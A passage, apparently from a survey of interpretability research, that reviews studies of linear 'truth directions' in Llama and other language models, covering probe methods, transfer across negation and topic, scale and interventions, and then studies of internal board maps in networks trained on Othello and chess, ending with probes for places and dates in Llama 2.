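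| Statement | Activations | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a capital | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| True, about another city | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, about a capital | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| False, about another city | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (1, 0). This direction fails to separate a true statement about an ordinary city from a false one about a capital. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), which classifies all four correctly because it cancels the effect of a city being a capital. But truth moves the activations along (1, 0). Logistic regression can therefore classify better while describing less accurately how the model stores truth, which matters when researchers try to change the model's answers.

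Marks and Tegmark also used a corrected version of the mass-mean probe, with the score θᵀΣ⁻¹h. The matrix Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. In the example, this produces nearly the same direction as logistic regression. They used the correction only for test statements of the same kind as the training statements, because activations for other kinds may vary differently.

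### Why transfer matters more than accuracy

High accuracy on held-out statements from the same dataset is weak evidence for a representation of truth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a classifier that used only short strings of characters and words from the text, with no language model. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets it did little better than guessing, but it reached 99% accuracy on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and 97% on the "smaller than" version. The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true. A probe on a language model's activations could use the same pattern.

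Wording cues rarely carry over to a different kind of statement. When Garg trained the wording classifier on both number datasets and tested it on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, it got 49% right. The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on the same two datasets got 97%. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have used something the model had computed about both kinds of statement.

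A probe might also create the separation itself, since it has thousands of adjustable weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by training four kinds of probe on a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with random weights. On statements about animal classes, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained model. So the information the probes used came from the model's training, but this check does not show whether it was about truth or something correlated with truth.

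A classifier can score far below chance when the cues it learned are reversed in the test statements. Garg's wording classifier, trained on "larger than" statements, got every "smaller than" statement wrong because the cues that had marked true statements now marked false ones. A probe on activations can fail in the same way.

### Three sizes of Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark studied Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements that the models could be expected to judge correctly, about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons between numbers. They also negated the city and Spanish statements by adding "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they used claims about companies, general claims labelled by people, and roughly 32,000 factual statements from CounterFact,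 a dataset other researchers built to study how models recall facts.

To choose which activations to study, the researchers first gave the 13-billion-parameter model a false statement about Chicago, preceded by two labelled examples. They replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from a true statement about Toronto, and measured how far this moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The swap had a large effect at the tokens for the city, the final answer, and the statement's last word and full stop. They used the activations from the end of the statement. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the same pattern appeared for cities but not for Spanish words, so this position may suit the largest model less well.

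They next plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. For number comparisons, the plots differed with size:

- At 7 billion parameters, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
- At 13 billion, true and false statements separated, but "larger than" and "smaller than" did so in opposite directions.
- At 70 billion, both kinds separated along a common direction.

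Marks and Tegmark suggest that models develop increasingly general abstractions as they grow, from surface features to something like truth. They propose that a model at an intermediate stage represents a feature that matches truth in one dataset and falsehood in another. In statements about cities, this feature could be a close association between two names. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in the true statement that Paris is in France and in the false statement that Paris is not in France.

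A little vector arithmetic shows what this predicts. Let t be the step in activations due to truth and f the step due to the other feature, at right angles to t. In one dataset, true and false statements differ by t + f, and in the opposite dataset by t − f. The cosine between these two steps is

(|t|² − |f|²) / (|t|² + |f|²).

The cosine is −0.6 if f is twice as long as t, 0 if they are equally long, and 0.6 if t is twice as long as f. At −0.6, the datasets separate in nearly opposite directions. With the step length and noise used earlier for the houses and dogs, a probe trained on one dataset would misclassify about 88% of the other at a cosine of −0.6 and about 12% at 0.6. The switch between 13 and 70 billion parameters could therefore happen without a new kind of representation, if truth was already represented in the smaller model and gradually became stronger than its competitor.

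Training on both datasets at once cancels f, because the average of t + f and t − f is t. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" together generalized better to the other datasets than probes trained on "larger than" alone, although neither training dataset resembles the others. At 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes trained on both classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly, whichever training method Marks and Tegmark used. Across all the datasets, probes generalized better in these two models than in the 7-billion-parameter model.

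The published accuracies of mass-mean probes, which Garg collects, show that the improvement was not uniform.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
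| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

Probes trained on a dataset together with its opposite transferred almost perfectly at both model sizes, so 13 billion parameters were enough for a truth direction that covers numbers, cities and Spanish. Probes trained on one dataset alone did worse. For number comparisons, the probe was wrong almost every time in the smaller model and about as accurate as guessing in the larger one. For cities, accuracy fell from 75% in the smaller model to 37% in the larger one. In the largest model, one line could separate true from false statements in both number datasets, as the plot suggested, but a probe trained on only one of them did not learn that line.

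With only three sizes, the ordering could also be due to chance. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their test statements can't be used to separate truth from common belief, and that results may differ in other model families.

### Truth or likelihood

Training teaches a model to predict probable text, and true statements are often more probable than false ones. For the Spanish statements, the correlation between truth and the probability the largest model gave the text was 0.95. A direction for probable text would therefore look like a truth direction on that dataset. Negation reverses the correlation, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the most probable country is still France, which makes the statement false. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words.

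As a control, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 passages that made no factual claim. Each ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, according to an earlier Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They trained probes to tell these endings apart, then used them to separate true statements from false ones. These probes did well on statements about Spanish words but worse than chance on several datasets where truth and probability conflict. The truth probes were therefore detecting more than how plausible the text was.

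### Changing the answers

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions when they answer. They intervened on Spanish statements using probes trained on other datasets. The prompt gave two labelled examples and then a new statement, and they recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" as the next word. For false statements, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement. They scaled this step to move the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true statement.

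They report the result as a normalized indirect effect:

(PD\*⁻ − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

PD⁺ is the average difference in probability for true statements, PD⁻ is the average for false ones, and PD\*⁻ is the average for false ones after the change. If PD⁺ is 0.8, PD⁻ is −0.6 and PD\*⁻ is 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. A value of 0 means the change did nothing, and a value of 1 means the model rates false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives the corresponding measure for turning true into false.

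The table compares the two model sizes for each set of training data. Contrast-consistent search finds a direction from pairs of statements with opposite truth values, without labels marking which statement is true.

| Training data | Probe | False to true, 13 billion | False to true, 70 billion | True to false, 13 billion | True to false, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
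| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
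| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Contrast-consistent search | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

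With logistic regression, every effect grows from 13 to 70 billion parameters, often several times over. With mass-mean probes trained on true and false statements, only three of the eight effects grow, and the effect of the cities direction on false statements falls from 0.77 to 0.58. The mass-mean results show that the smaller model was already using a truth direction that logistic regression had failed to find, possibly for the reason in the capital-city example. Logistic regression alone would therefore exaggerate how much more important truth becomes to the model's answers as it grows.

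The interventions do not clearly separate truth from probability. The mass-mean direction for likely text changed false answers to true about as well as most truth directions did, at 0.70 and 0.68, probably because truth and probability almost coincide for the Spanish statements on which all the interventions were run. A test on negated statements would separate the two better. A probe's accuracy was also a poor predictor of its effect in the interventions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on Spanish words but cut the mass-mean effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26.

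### Parameter count and negation

Bao and colleagues tested whether a truth direction also holds for negated statements in a wider set of models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics, including animal classes, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They compared two generations of Llama and, in an appendix, Mistral-7B, a model from another developer.

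| Model | Parameters (billions) | Topics on which probes transferred, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Mistral | 7 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 70 | 6 |

Within each generation of Llama, the larger model did better. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Mistral did far better than Llama 2 at the same size, so parameter count alone cannot explain the results. Bao and colleagues conclude that a consistent truth direction depends on a model's general capability, which also reflects its training data and methods. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on several times as much text as Llama 2.

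The number of topics on which a probe succeeds is a coarse measure, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, whether it was 0.51 or 0.99. If the scores were noise around 0.5, a model would succeed on at least four of six topics about a third of the time. It would fail on all six only one time in 64, so the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's failure on all six suggests that its probes pointed the wrong way on negated statements. That would mean the model represented something relevant to truth, but a competing feature dominated it.

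The researchers also used one layer from each model, the layer where representations of true and false statements differed most relative to the variation within each group. This was layer 12 for both the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and layer 33 for the largest model. If transfer depends on the layer, a model could seem to lack a general truth direction because the researchers tested too early a layer.

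### The same reversal inside one model

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities classified other plain statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers classified negated statements well too.

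Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between true and false statements came from the direction that reverses under negation (f) and how much came from the general direction, which does not (t). At layer 7, f accounted for about 38% and t for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 t was ahead, so t overtakes f about a third of the way through the network. Bao and colleagues read the untuned version of this model at layer 12 and the tuned version at layer 13, close to the point where a probe trained on plain statements should do no better than guessing on negated ones. Their two failed topics may reflect that choice of layers.

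Marks and Tegmark found the same pattern across three model sizes and across the layers of one model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In its early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and finally the same. Small models usually have fewer layers, and a fixed rule for choosing the layer may select a layer at an earlier stage of this sequence.

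Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer between plain, negated and joined statements about cities in all four models they tested, the smallest being Gemma 2 with 2.1 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a truth direction robust to negation needs tens of billions of parameters. However, all four models were instruction-tuned, and this comparison covered only cities.

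An even smaller model can represent truth across negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Averaging the truth steps for plain and negated statements gave a general direction with an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between the two steps was −0.415, which by the formula above makes the reversing feature about one and a half times as strong as truth. Researchers who trained a probe only on plain statements would miss the weaker signal and might conclude that the model had no general truth direction.

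Vicidomini also found that the apparent strength of the direction depended on which facts the model could complete correctly. On 45 pairs of common facts, the single direction reached an AUROC of 0.938, and a logistic probe on all the activations reached 0.989. On CounterFact, where the model completed only 32% of a sample of statements correctly, the figures were 0.792 and 0.854. On a mixture of CounterFact and trickier questions, the single direction fell to 0.638, while the logistic probe stayed at 0.841. A small model may therefore score worse than a large one because it can complete fewer of the facts in the test. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing each model only on facts it can complete, or at least by reporting the share it can complete.

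### Where transfer stops

Counting is a harder test than negation or a change of topic, and the probes largely failed when Poulis and colleagues tested them on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on counts over two cities, which a model can check by comparing two facts, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A new probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so some of the information was present in a different form. Probes trained on sums with one operation also transferred poorly to sums with two or three. Yet at layer 25 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a probe trained on single sums reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. Some directions therefore work across very different subjects, and the limit seems to come from how many intermediate results the model has to track.

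Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more negative conclusion. They asked models questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and school mathematics, and trained probes to tell whether the model's own answer was right. Most probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 with probes for other tasks and transferred poorly. The exceptions were probes for similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, which had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Probes trained on six tasks did worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task.

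"Orthogonal" is a little strong for cosines that are often well above 0, and the probes used by Azizian and colleagues measured something different from those of Marks and Tegmark. Whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem is correct depends on how it worked out the answer, and activations at the end of the answer may reflect confidence, difficulty or a reasoning error, whereas the truth of "Paris is in France" depends on one stored fact. Azizian and colleagues also used only models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so their results cannot show whether the directions become more similar as models grow. Bao and colleagues did find transfer from simple statements to trivia questions in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Keeping only the answers that the probe judged true raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, a useful gain, though more than a third of the answers kept were still wrong.

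*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by proposing that models have truth directions at several levels of generality, some covering many domains and others only one. If so, some probes could work across many domains, while others would be expected to fail between distant ones. In the paper's experiments, domain-specific directions changed the model's behaviour more effectively than general ones. One suggested reason is that a general probe combines several specific directions, and only the specific directions affect the output. In that case, a larger model could give better general probes without using a more general concept of truth. The study also found that training after the next-word prediction stage substantially reorganizes truth directions, which is another reason to compare base models with base models.

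### A truth direction in one layer

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a truth direction does not require a large network, by producing one in a network with a single layer. They trained it on four-token sequences containing two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes were correct in most sequences and random in the rest, so an incorrect first attribute was a sign that the second would be unreliable too.

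Ravfogel and colleagues' truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A truth direction is useful when the data has this pattern. They found some support for the hypothesis in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether events had happened. About 2.1% of the confidently labelled events were marked as not having happened, and two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent.

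A network that keeps track of truth predicts the second attribute better. If a share ρ of sequences is true and there are many possible attributes, the saving per sequence approaches

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The entropy of the true/false label is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and 0.01 bits when 99.9% are. In the experiments, a truth direction still formed at 99.9%, though later in training. None formed when every training sequence was true and the network could learn where to direct its attention.

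The mechanism they analysed in a simplified version of the network compares a remembered attribute with the one in the text. If the first subject is France, for example, the network retrieves "Paris" from memory and subtracts the attribute in the text. The two cancel if the text has "Paris", but "Rome" leaves a remainder. The remainder differs for each fact, so no single direction separates true from false at this point. But the remainder always makes the activations longer, and the network's normalization step then divides them by their length.

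If the activations also contain a fixed part of size 1, they are (1, 0, 0) for a true statement and (1, 1, −1) for a false one. Normalization leaves the first unchanged but divides the second by its length, √3, which shrinks its first number to 0.58. The first number is therefore larger for every true statement than for every false one, so one direction separates them. The same shrinking makes the network less confident about its next prediction after a false statement, which fits the data.

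Training had two phases. In the first, when 99% of the training sequences were true, the network memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches and then predicted the correct attribute even in false sequences, where that prediction was wrong. In the second, the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around when the network began to lower its confidence after false statements. Small language models with two, five and nine layers, trained on pairs of CounterFact sentences, went through the same phases.

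Ravfogel and colleagues found a smoother version in a real model, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, by examining copies saved at different points in its training. They placed a statement after several true or several false ones and trained a probe to distinguish the two contexts.

| Training step | Share of facts completed correctly | AUROC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.383 |
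| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 0.822 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.831 |

The probe improved as the model gained knowledge, before memorization was complete. The model's size stayed constant, so the improvement came from training alone. Normalization produces the separation in the toy network, but Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that it does so in Pythia, and they expect real models to use other mechanisms as well. Their data condition did have the predicted effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones, and moving the activations towards the average for true statements raised it again.

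The toy network is a counterexample to the claim that a linear representation of truth requires a large model. It had one layer and a width of 256, and it needed memorized facts and training text in which falsehoods cluster. But its facts all had the same form, with no negation and no change of topic, so its truth direction is not abstract in Marks and Tegmark's sense. Ravfogel and colleagues leave for future work whether small networks can form a direction that covers several types of fact.

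The stronger claim is that only larger models have a truth direction general enough to cover negation and different topics. Results from models with 1.5 and 2.1 billion parameters are evidence against this for negation, at least for simple facts. The evidence for transfer between topics is strongest in models with at least 8 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did clearly worse than larger models in its family. This suggests that size helps within one family, but the smallest Llama 2 model may have known fewer facts, and researchers examined its activations at only one layer.

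The remaining evidence fits sharpening better than a new level of organization. If a truth signal grew steadily relative to a competing feature, a small model would have opposite directions and a large model a shared one, even if the signal were present at every size. Researchers could check this by measuring the strengths of the truth signal (t) and the competing feature (f) at every layer in a family of models trained on the same text, such as Pythia, using only facts that each model knows. A smooth rise in the ratio of t to f with model size would support sharpening. If t were indistinguishable from zero below some size, that would support the claim that the truth signal emerges with scale.

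## Testing for an internal map of a game board or the world

In the truth experiments, a direction that matched the labels could also reflect how probable a sentence was. Board games remove much of this doubt. A short program can replay the moves and compute the position after each one, so researchers know the correct label for every square. The training text contains only moves, so if a probe can read the position from the activations, either the network or the probe computed it. A control can help determine which.

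Researchers often call such an internal map a world model, but the term has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, the activations contain a readable description of a situation. In the strong sense, the network also uses that description and updates it correctly when something changes, even in unfamiliar situations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the weak sense and reports that a large model represents spatial relations in a consistent linear form. It does not test movement or whether objects persist.

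### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on many later moves, so a list of the moves doesn't show it directly.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network had 8 layers, a width of 512 and about 25 million parameters. Each token named one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and the network received no information about the rules or the shape of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also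 trained a network on data that left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been reciting memorized games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer of the model, while probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer.

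A strong probe can be misleading. In the extreme case, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, it could extract the moves from the activations and compute the board itself. To test for this, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a network with random parameters, whose activations still carry traces of the moves. The stronger probes were wrong on about 26% of squares there, hardly better than linear ones. They could not compute the board from an arbitrary encoding of the moves, so the trained network had done most of the computation. The control does not show that it had done all of it, since the network might store simpler features that the probe combines.

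To test whether the network used the map, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, for example from white to black. They let the network continue and compared its top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Errors also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, in a second set of 1,000 cases where the edited positions could never arise in legal play.

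### A map that linear probes missed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could read the board from the same network, whose map Li and colleagues had concluded was nonlinear. The probes were right on about 75% of squares when discs were labelled black or white, and on 99.6% when each disc was labelled by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

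The recoding works because the network predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both once "mine" and "yours" replace the colours. A simplified example shows why a linear probe cannot recover the colours. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Another is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is.

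| Player about to move | Disc on the square | First number (whose disc) | Second number (whose turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

The first number alone separates "mine" from "yours". The disc is black when the two numbers match and white when they differ. No weighted sum of the numbers can separate the two colours, because the black cases and the white cases both average (0, 0). A probe with an extra layer can check whether the numbers match, which would explain why the stronger probes succeeded. The example also accounts for the 75% score. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognizes empty squares and guesses the colours of the rest is right about three times in four.

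A study that used only linear probes for black and white would have reported that the network had no representation of the board, although it had an almost perfect one. The same mistake could make a representation seem to emerge with scale if a small model and a large one encode a variable differently. A stronger probe can help detect this mistake. If it succeeds where a linear probe fails, but fails on an untrained network, the information is probably present in a form the researchers have not guessed.

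The choice of control matters too. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network was right on about 35% of squares. Guessing each square's most common state at each point in the game was right on 61.8%, so it is the harder baseline to beat.

Nanda and colleagues edited the model's internal board just by adding the linear direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

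However, the internal board does not explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and it does so more often as the game goes on. Few squares are empty late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the internal board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut. By the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, the board is a good but incomplete higher-level description of this network.

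### What size adds in small networks

Krakauer and colleagues also objected that the Othello experiment did not increase the network's scale. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, varied the depth from one layer to eight (about 3 million to 25 million parameters). Even the smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and its activations contained a linear map of the board that marked pieces as "mine" or "yours".

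The map became more accurate as more layers processed the moves. After the first layer it was about 91% accurate, whether the network had one, four or eight layers. In the eight-layer network, accuracy rose to 98.3% after the fourth layer and 99.5% after the sixth. On a 64-square board, that is an improvement from about six wrong squares per board to about one in every three boards.

Hazineh and colleagues also edited the map at each layer. In one-layer networks, the edits did not change the predicted moves as they should have if the network used the map. In a network with four layers and about 13 million parameters, the edits worked about as well as in the largest network. So a network can contain a map without using it, but the networks began using theirs somewhere between one and four layers, when they were still hundreds of times smaller than the smallest Llama 2. All the networks had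 the same width, so the extra layers made the difference.

Chess is harder, because each square can hold any of twelve pieces or be empty. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on the text of 16 million human games, read one character at a time. Following Nanda and colleagues, he trained separate linear probes for White's and Black's moves. To intervene, he found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, and checked whether the network's new moves were legal without the piece.

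| Measure (%) | 8 layers, 25 million parameters | 16 layers, 50 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Squares classified correctly | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Squares classified correctly, untrained network | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Moves legal on the edited board, activations unchanged | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Moves legal on the edited board, piece removed from activations | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| Players classified correctly as strong or weak | 88.6 | 90.5 |
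| Players classified correctly, untrained network | 70.2 | 69.3 |

The larger network has a slightly better map and responds slightly better to the edits. Accuracy is near 100%, so the improvement is clearer in the average number of wrong squares per board, which falls from about 0.58 to 0.26. The map is most accurate three-quarters of the way through both networks, at layer 6 of 8 in one and layer 12 of 16 in the other. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but both networks clearly have an internal board that affects their moves.

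The last two rows concern the skill of the players, which the game text does not state. Karvonen found a direction for skill in the networks' activations and added it while the networks played Stockfish, a chess program, at its lowest level. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the smaller network's win rate from 15.7% to 31.3% and the larger one's from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests the larger network may have gained more because it had learned more about strong play.

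### Size compared with training data

An earlier chess study, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), varied both the size of the network and the number of training games. It needed no probe because it wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination. The network was given a game and the starting square of the next move, such as f1, and the researchers checked whether the destination it predicted was legal for the piece there. The three networks had the dimensions of GPT-2 models, which imply roughly 85, 115 and 300 million parameters, but were trained only on chess. The table gives the percentage of predicted destinations that were legal.

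| Training games | 85 million parameters | 115 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 72.3 | 67.8 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 98.2 |

Training on more games raised the smallest network's score by almost 24 points. Adding parameters lowered the score when there were few games, probably because of overfitting, and raised it by half a point when there were many. Karvonen's 25-million-parameter network, trained on 80 times as many games as the largest set here, made legal moves 99.6% of the time. The two tests differ slightly, but within this range the number of games clearly mattered more than the number of parameters.

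Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to seven language models, ranging from the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, to Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with 7 billion each. They trained each model on Othello, both from scratch and after ordinary language training. With the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With less data, larger models trained from scratch were not consistently more accurate. After 20,000 games, GPT-2's error rate was 26.8%, while the three largest models had rates between 34% and 38%. After 2 million games, the largest models had slightly lower error rates.

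Within each family, larger versions made fewer errors after 20,000 games. The comparison between families is less clear, partly because Yuan and Søgaard trained only small add-on modules in Llama 2 and Mistral. Prior language training often made the results worse.

They also argue that the models learn similar boards. They fitted a mapping from one model's activations to another's and found cosine similarities of 69% to 97%. This is weaker evidence of an accurate map than a probe for each square, because the models they compared, trained on 20,000 games, still predicted illegal moves more than a quarter of the time in random games. The models could resemble one another because they use recent moves in similar ways.

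The game experiments show that a small network trained on a single game can form an internal map of the board. The same may not be true of a general-purpose model with 25 million parameters, since it would have to spread its capacity over everything people write about.

### Whole positions and unfamiliar games

A network can score well on individual squares yet rarely get the whole board right. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, built a stricter test from 10 million human chess games. After every move, the network must give 75 labels, covering the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is, the castling rights and other details. An answer counts as exact only if every label is right. They trained the networks directly on these labels, so the test measures whether a network of a given size can learn to track the board, not whether the map arises from predicting moves.

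The networks were tested on new human games and on games of random legal moves, which reach positions that rarely occur in human games. The table gives the results for the transformers.

| Parameters (millions) | Human games, labels correct (%) | Human games, exact positions (%) | Random games, labels correct (%) | Random games, exact positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 95.8 | 26.7 | 85.4 | 2.6 |
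| 7.8 | 99.5 | 74.4 | 92.5 | 8.6 |
| 18.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 59.5 |
| 36.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 72.9 |

On human games, the share of exact positions jumps from 27% to 74% while the share of correct labels rises by less than four points, so counting only exact positions makes a gradual improvement look sudden. At 18 million parameters and above, the human games no longer distinguish the networks, but the map is still incomplete, since even the largest transformer tracked only 4.9% of the random games correctly from start to finish.

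Part of this gap comes from length, because the random games average about 330 moves and the human games about 70. Walker and Lyons therefore cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones. At about 40 million parameters, the four types of network they compared got 96.6% to 99.0% of positions exactly right on the shortened games, compared with at least 99.95% on human games. Unfamiliar moves cannot explain the remaining difference, because every move in the random games appeared somewhere in training.

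The size at which tracking becomes reliable also depends on the type of network. At about 8 million parameters, three recurrent networks (the same broad type as the sentiment network) got 97% to 99% of the positions in human games exactly right, compared with 74% for the transformer. These results are the best evidence from games that size improves a map, particularly outside familiar positions. The improvement continues through the largest networks tested and looks like an existing map becoming more accurate.

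### Places and dates in general-purpose models

Nobody can list everything an ordinary text describes the way they can list the pieces on a game board, but some facts about the world, such as a city's coordinates, have exact values. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used probes to predict the coordinates of cities and countries from small language models such as BERT and GPT-2. The average error was 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, though larger models did better.

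Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, repeated the test on much larger models and datasets. They ran 39,585 place names through Llama 2 and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of each name. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of news headlines. The score, R², compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

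R² = 1 − Σ(true value − prediction)² / Σ(true value − average)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than always predicting the average scores 0. The table gives the scores on names the probe was not trained on.

| Dataset | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
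| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
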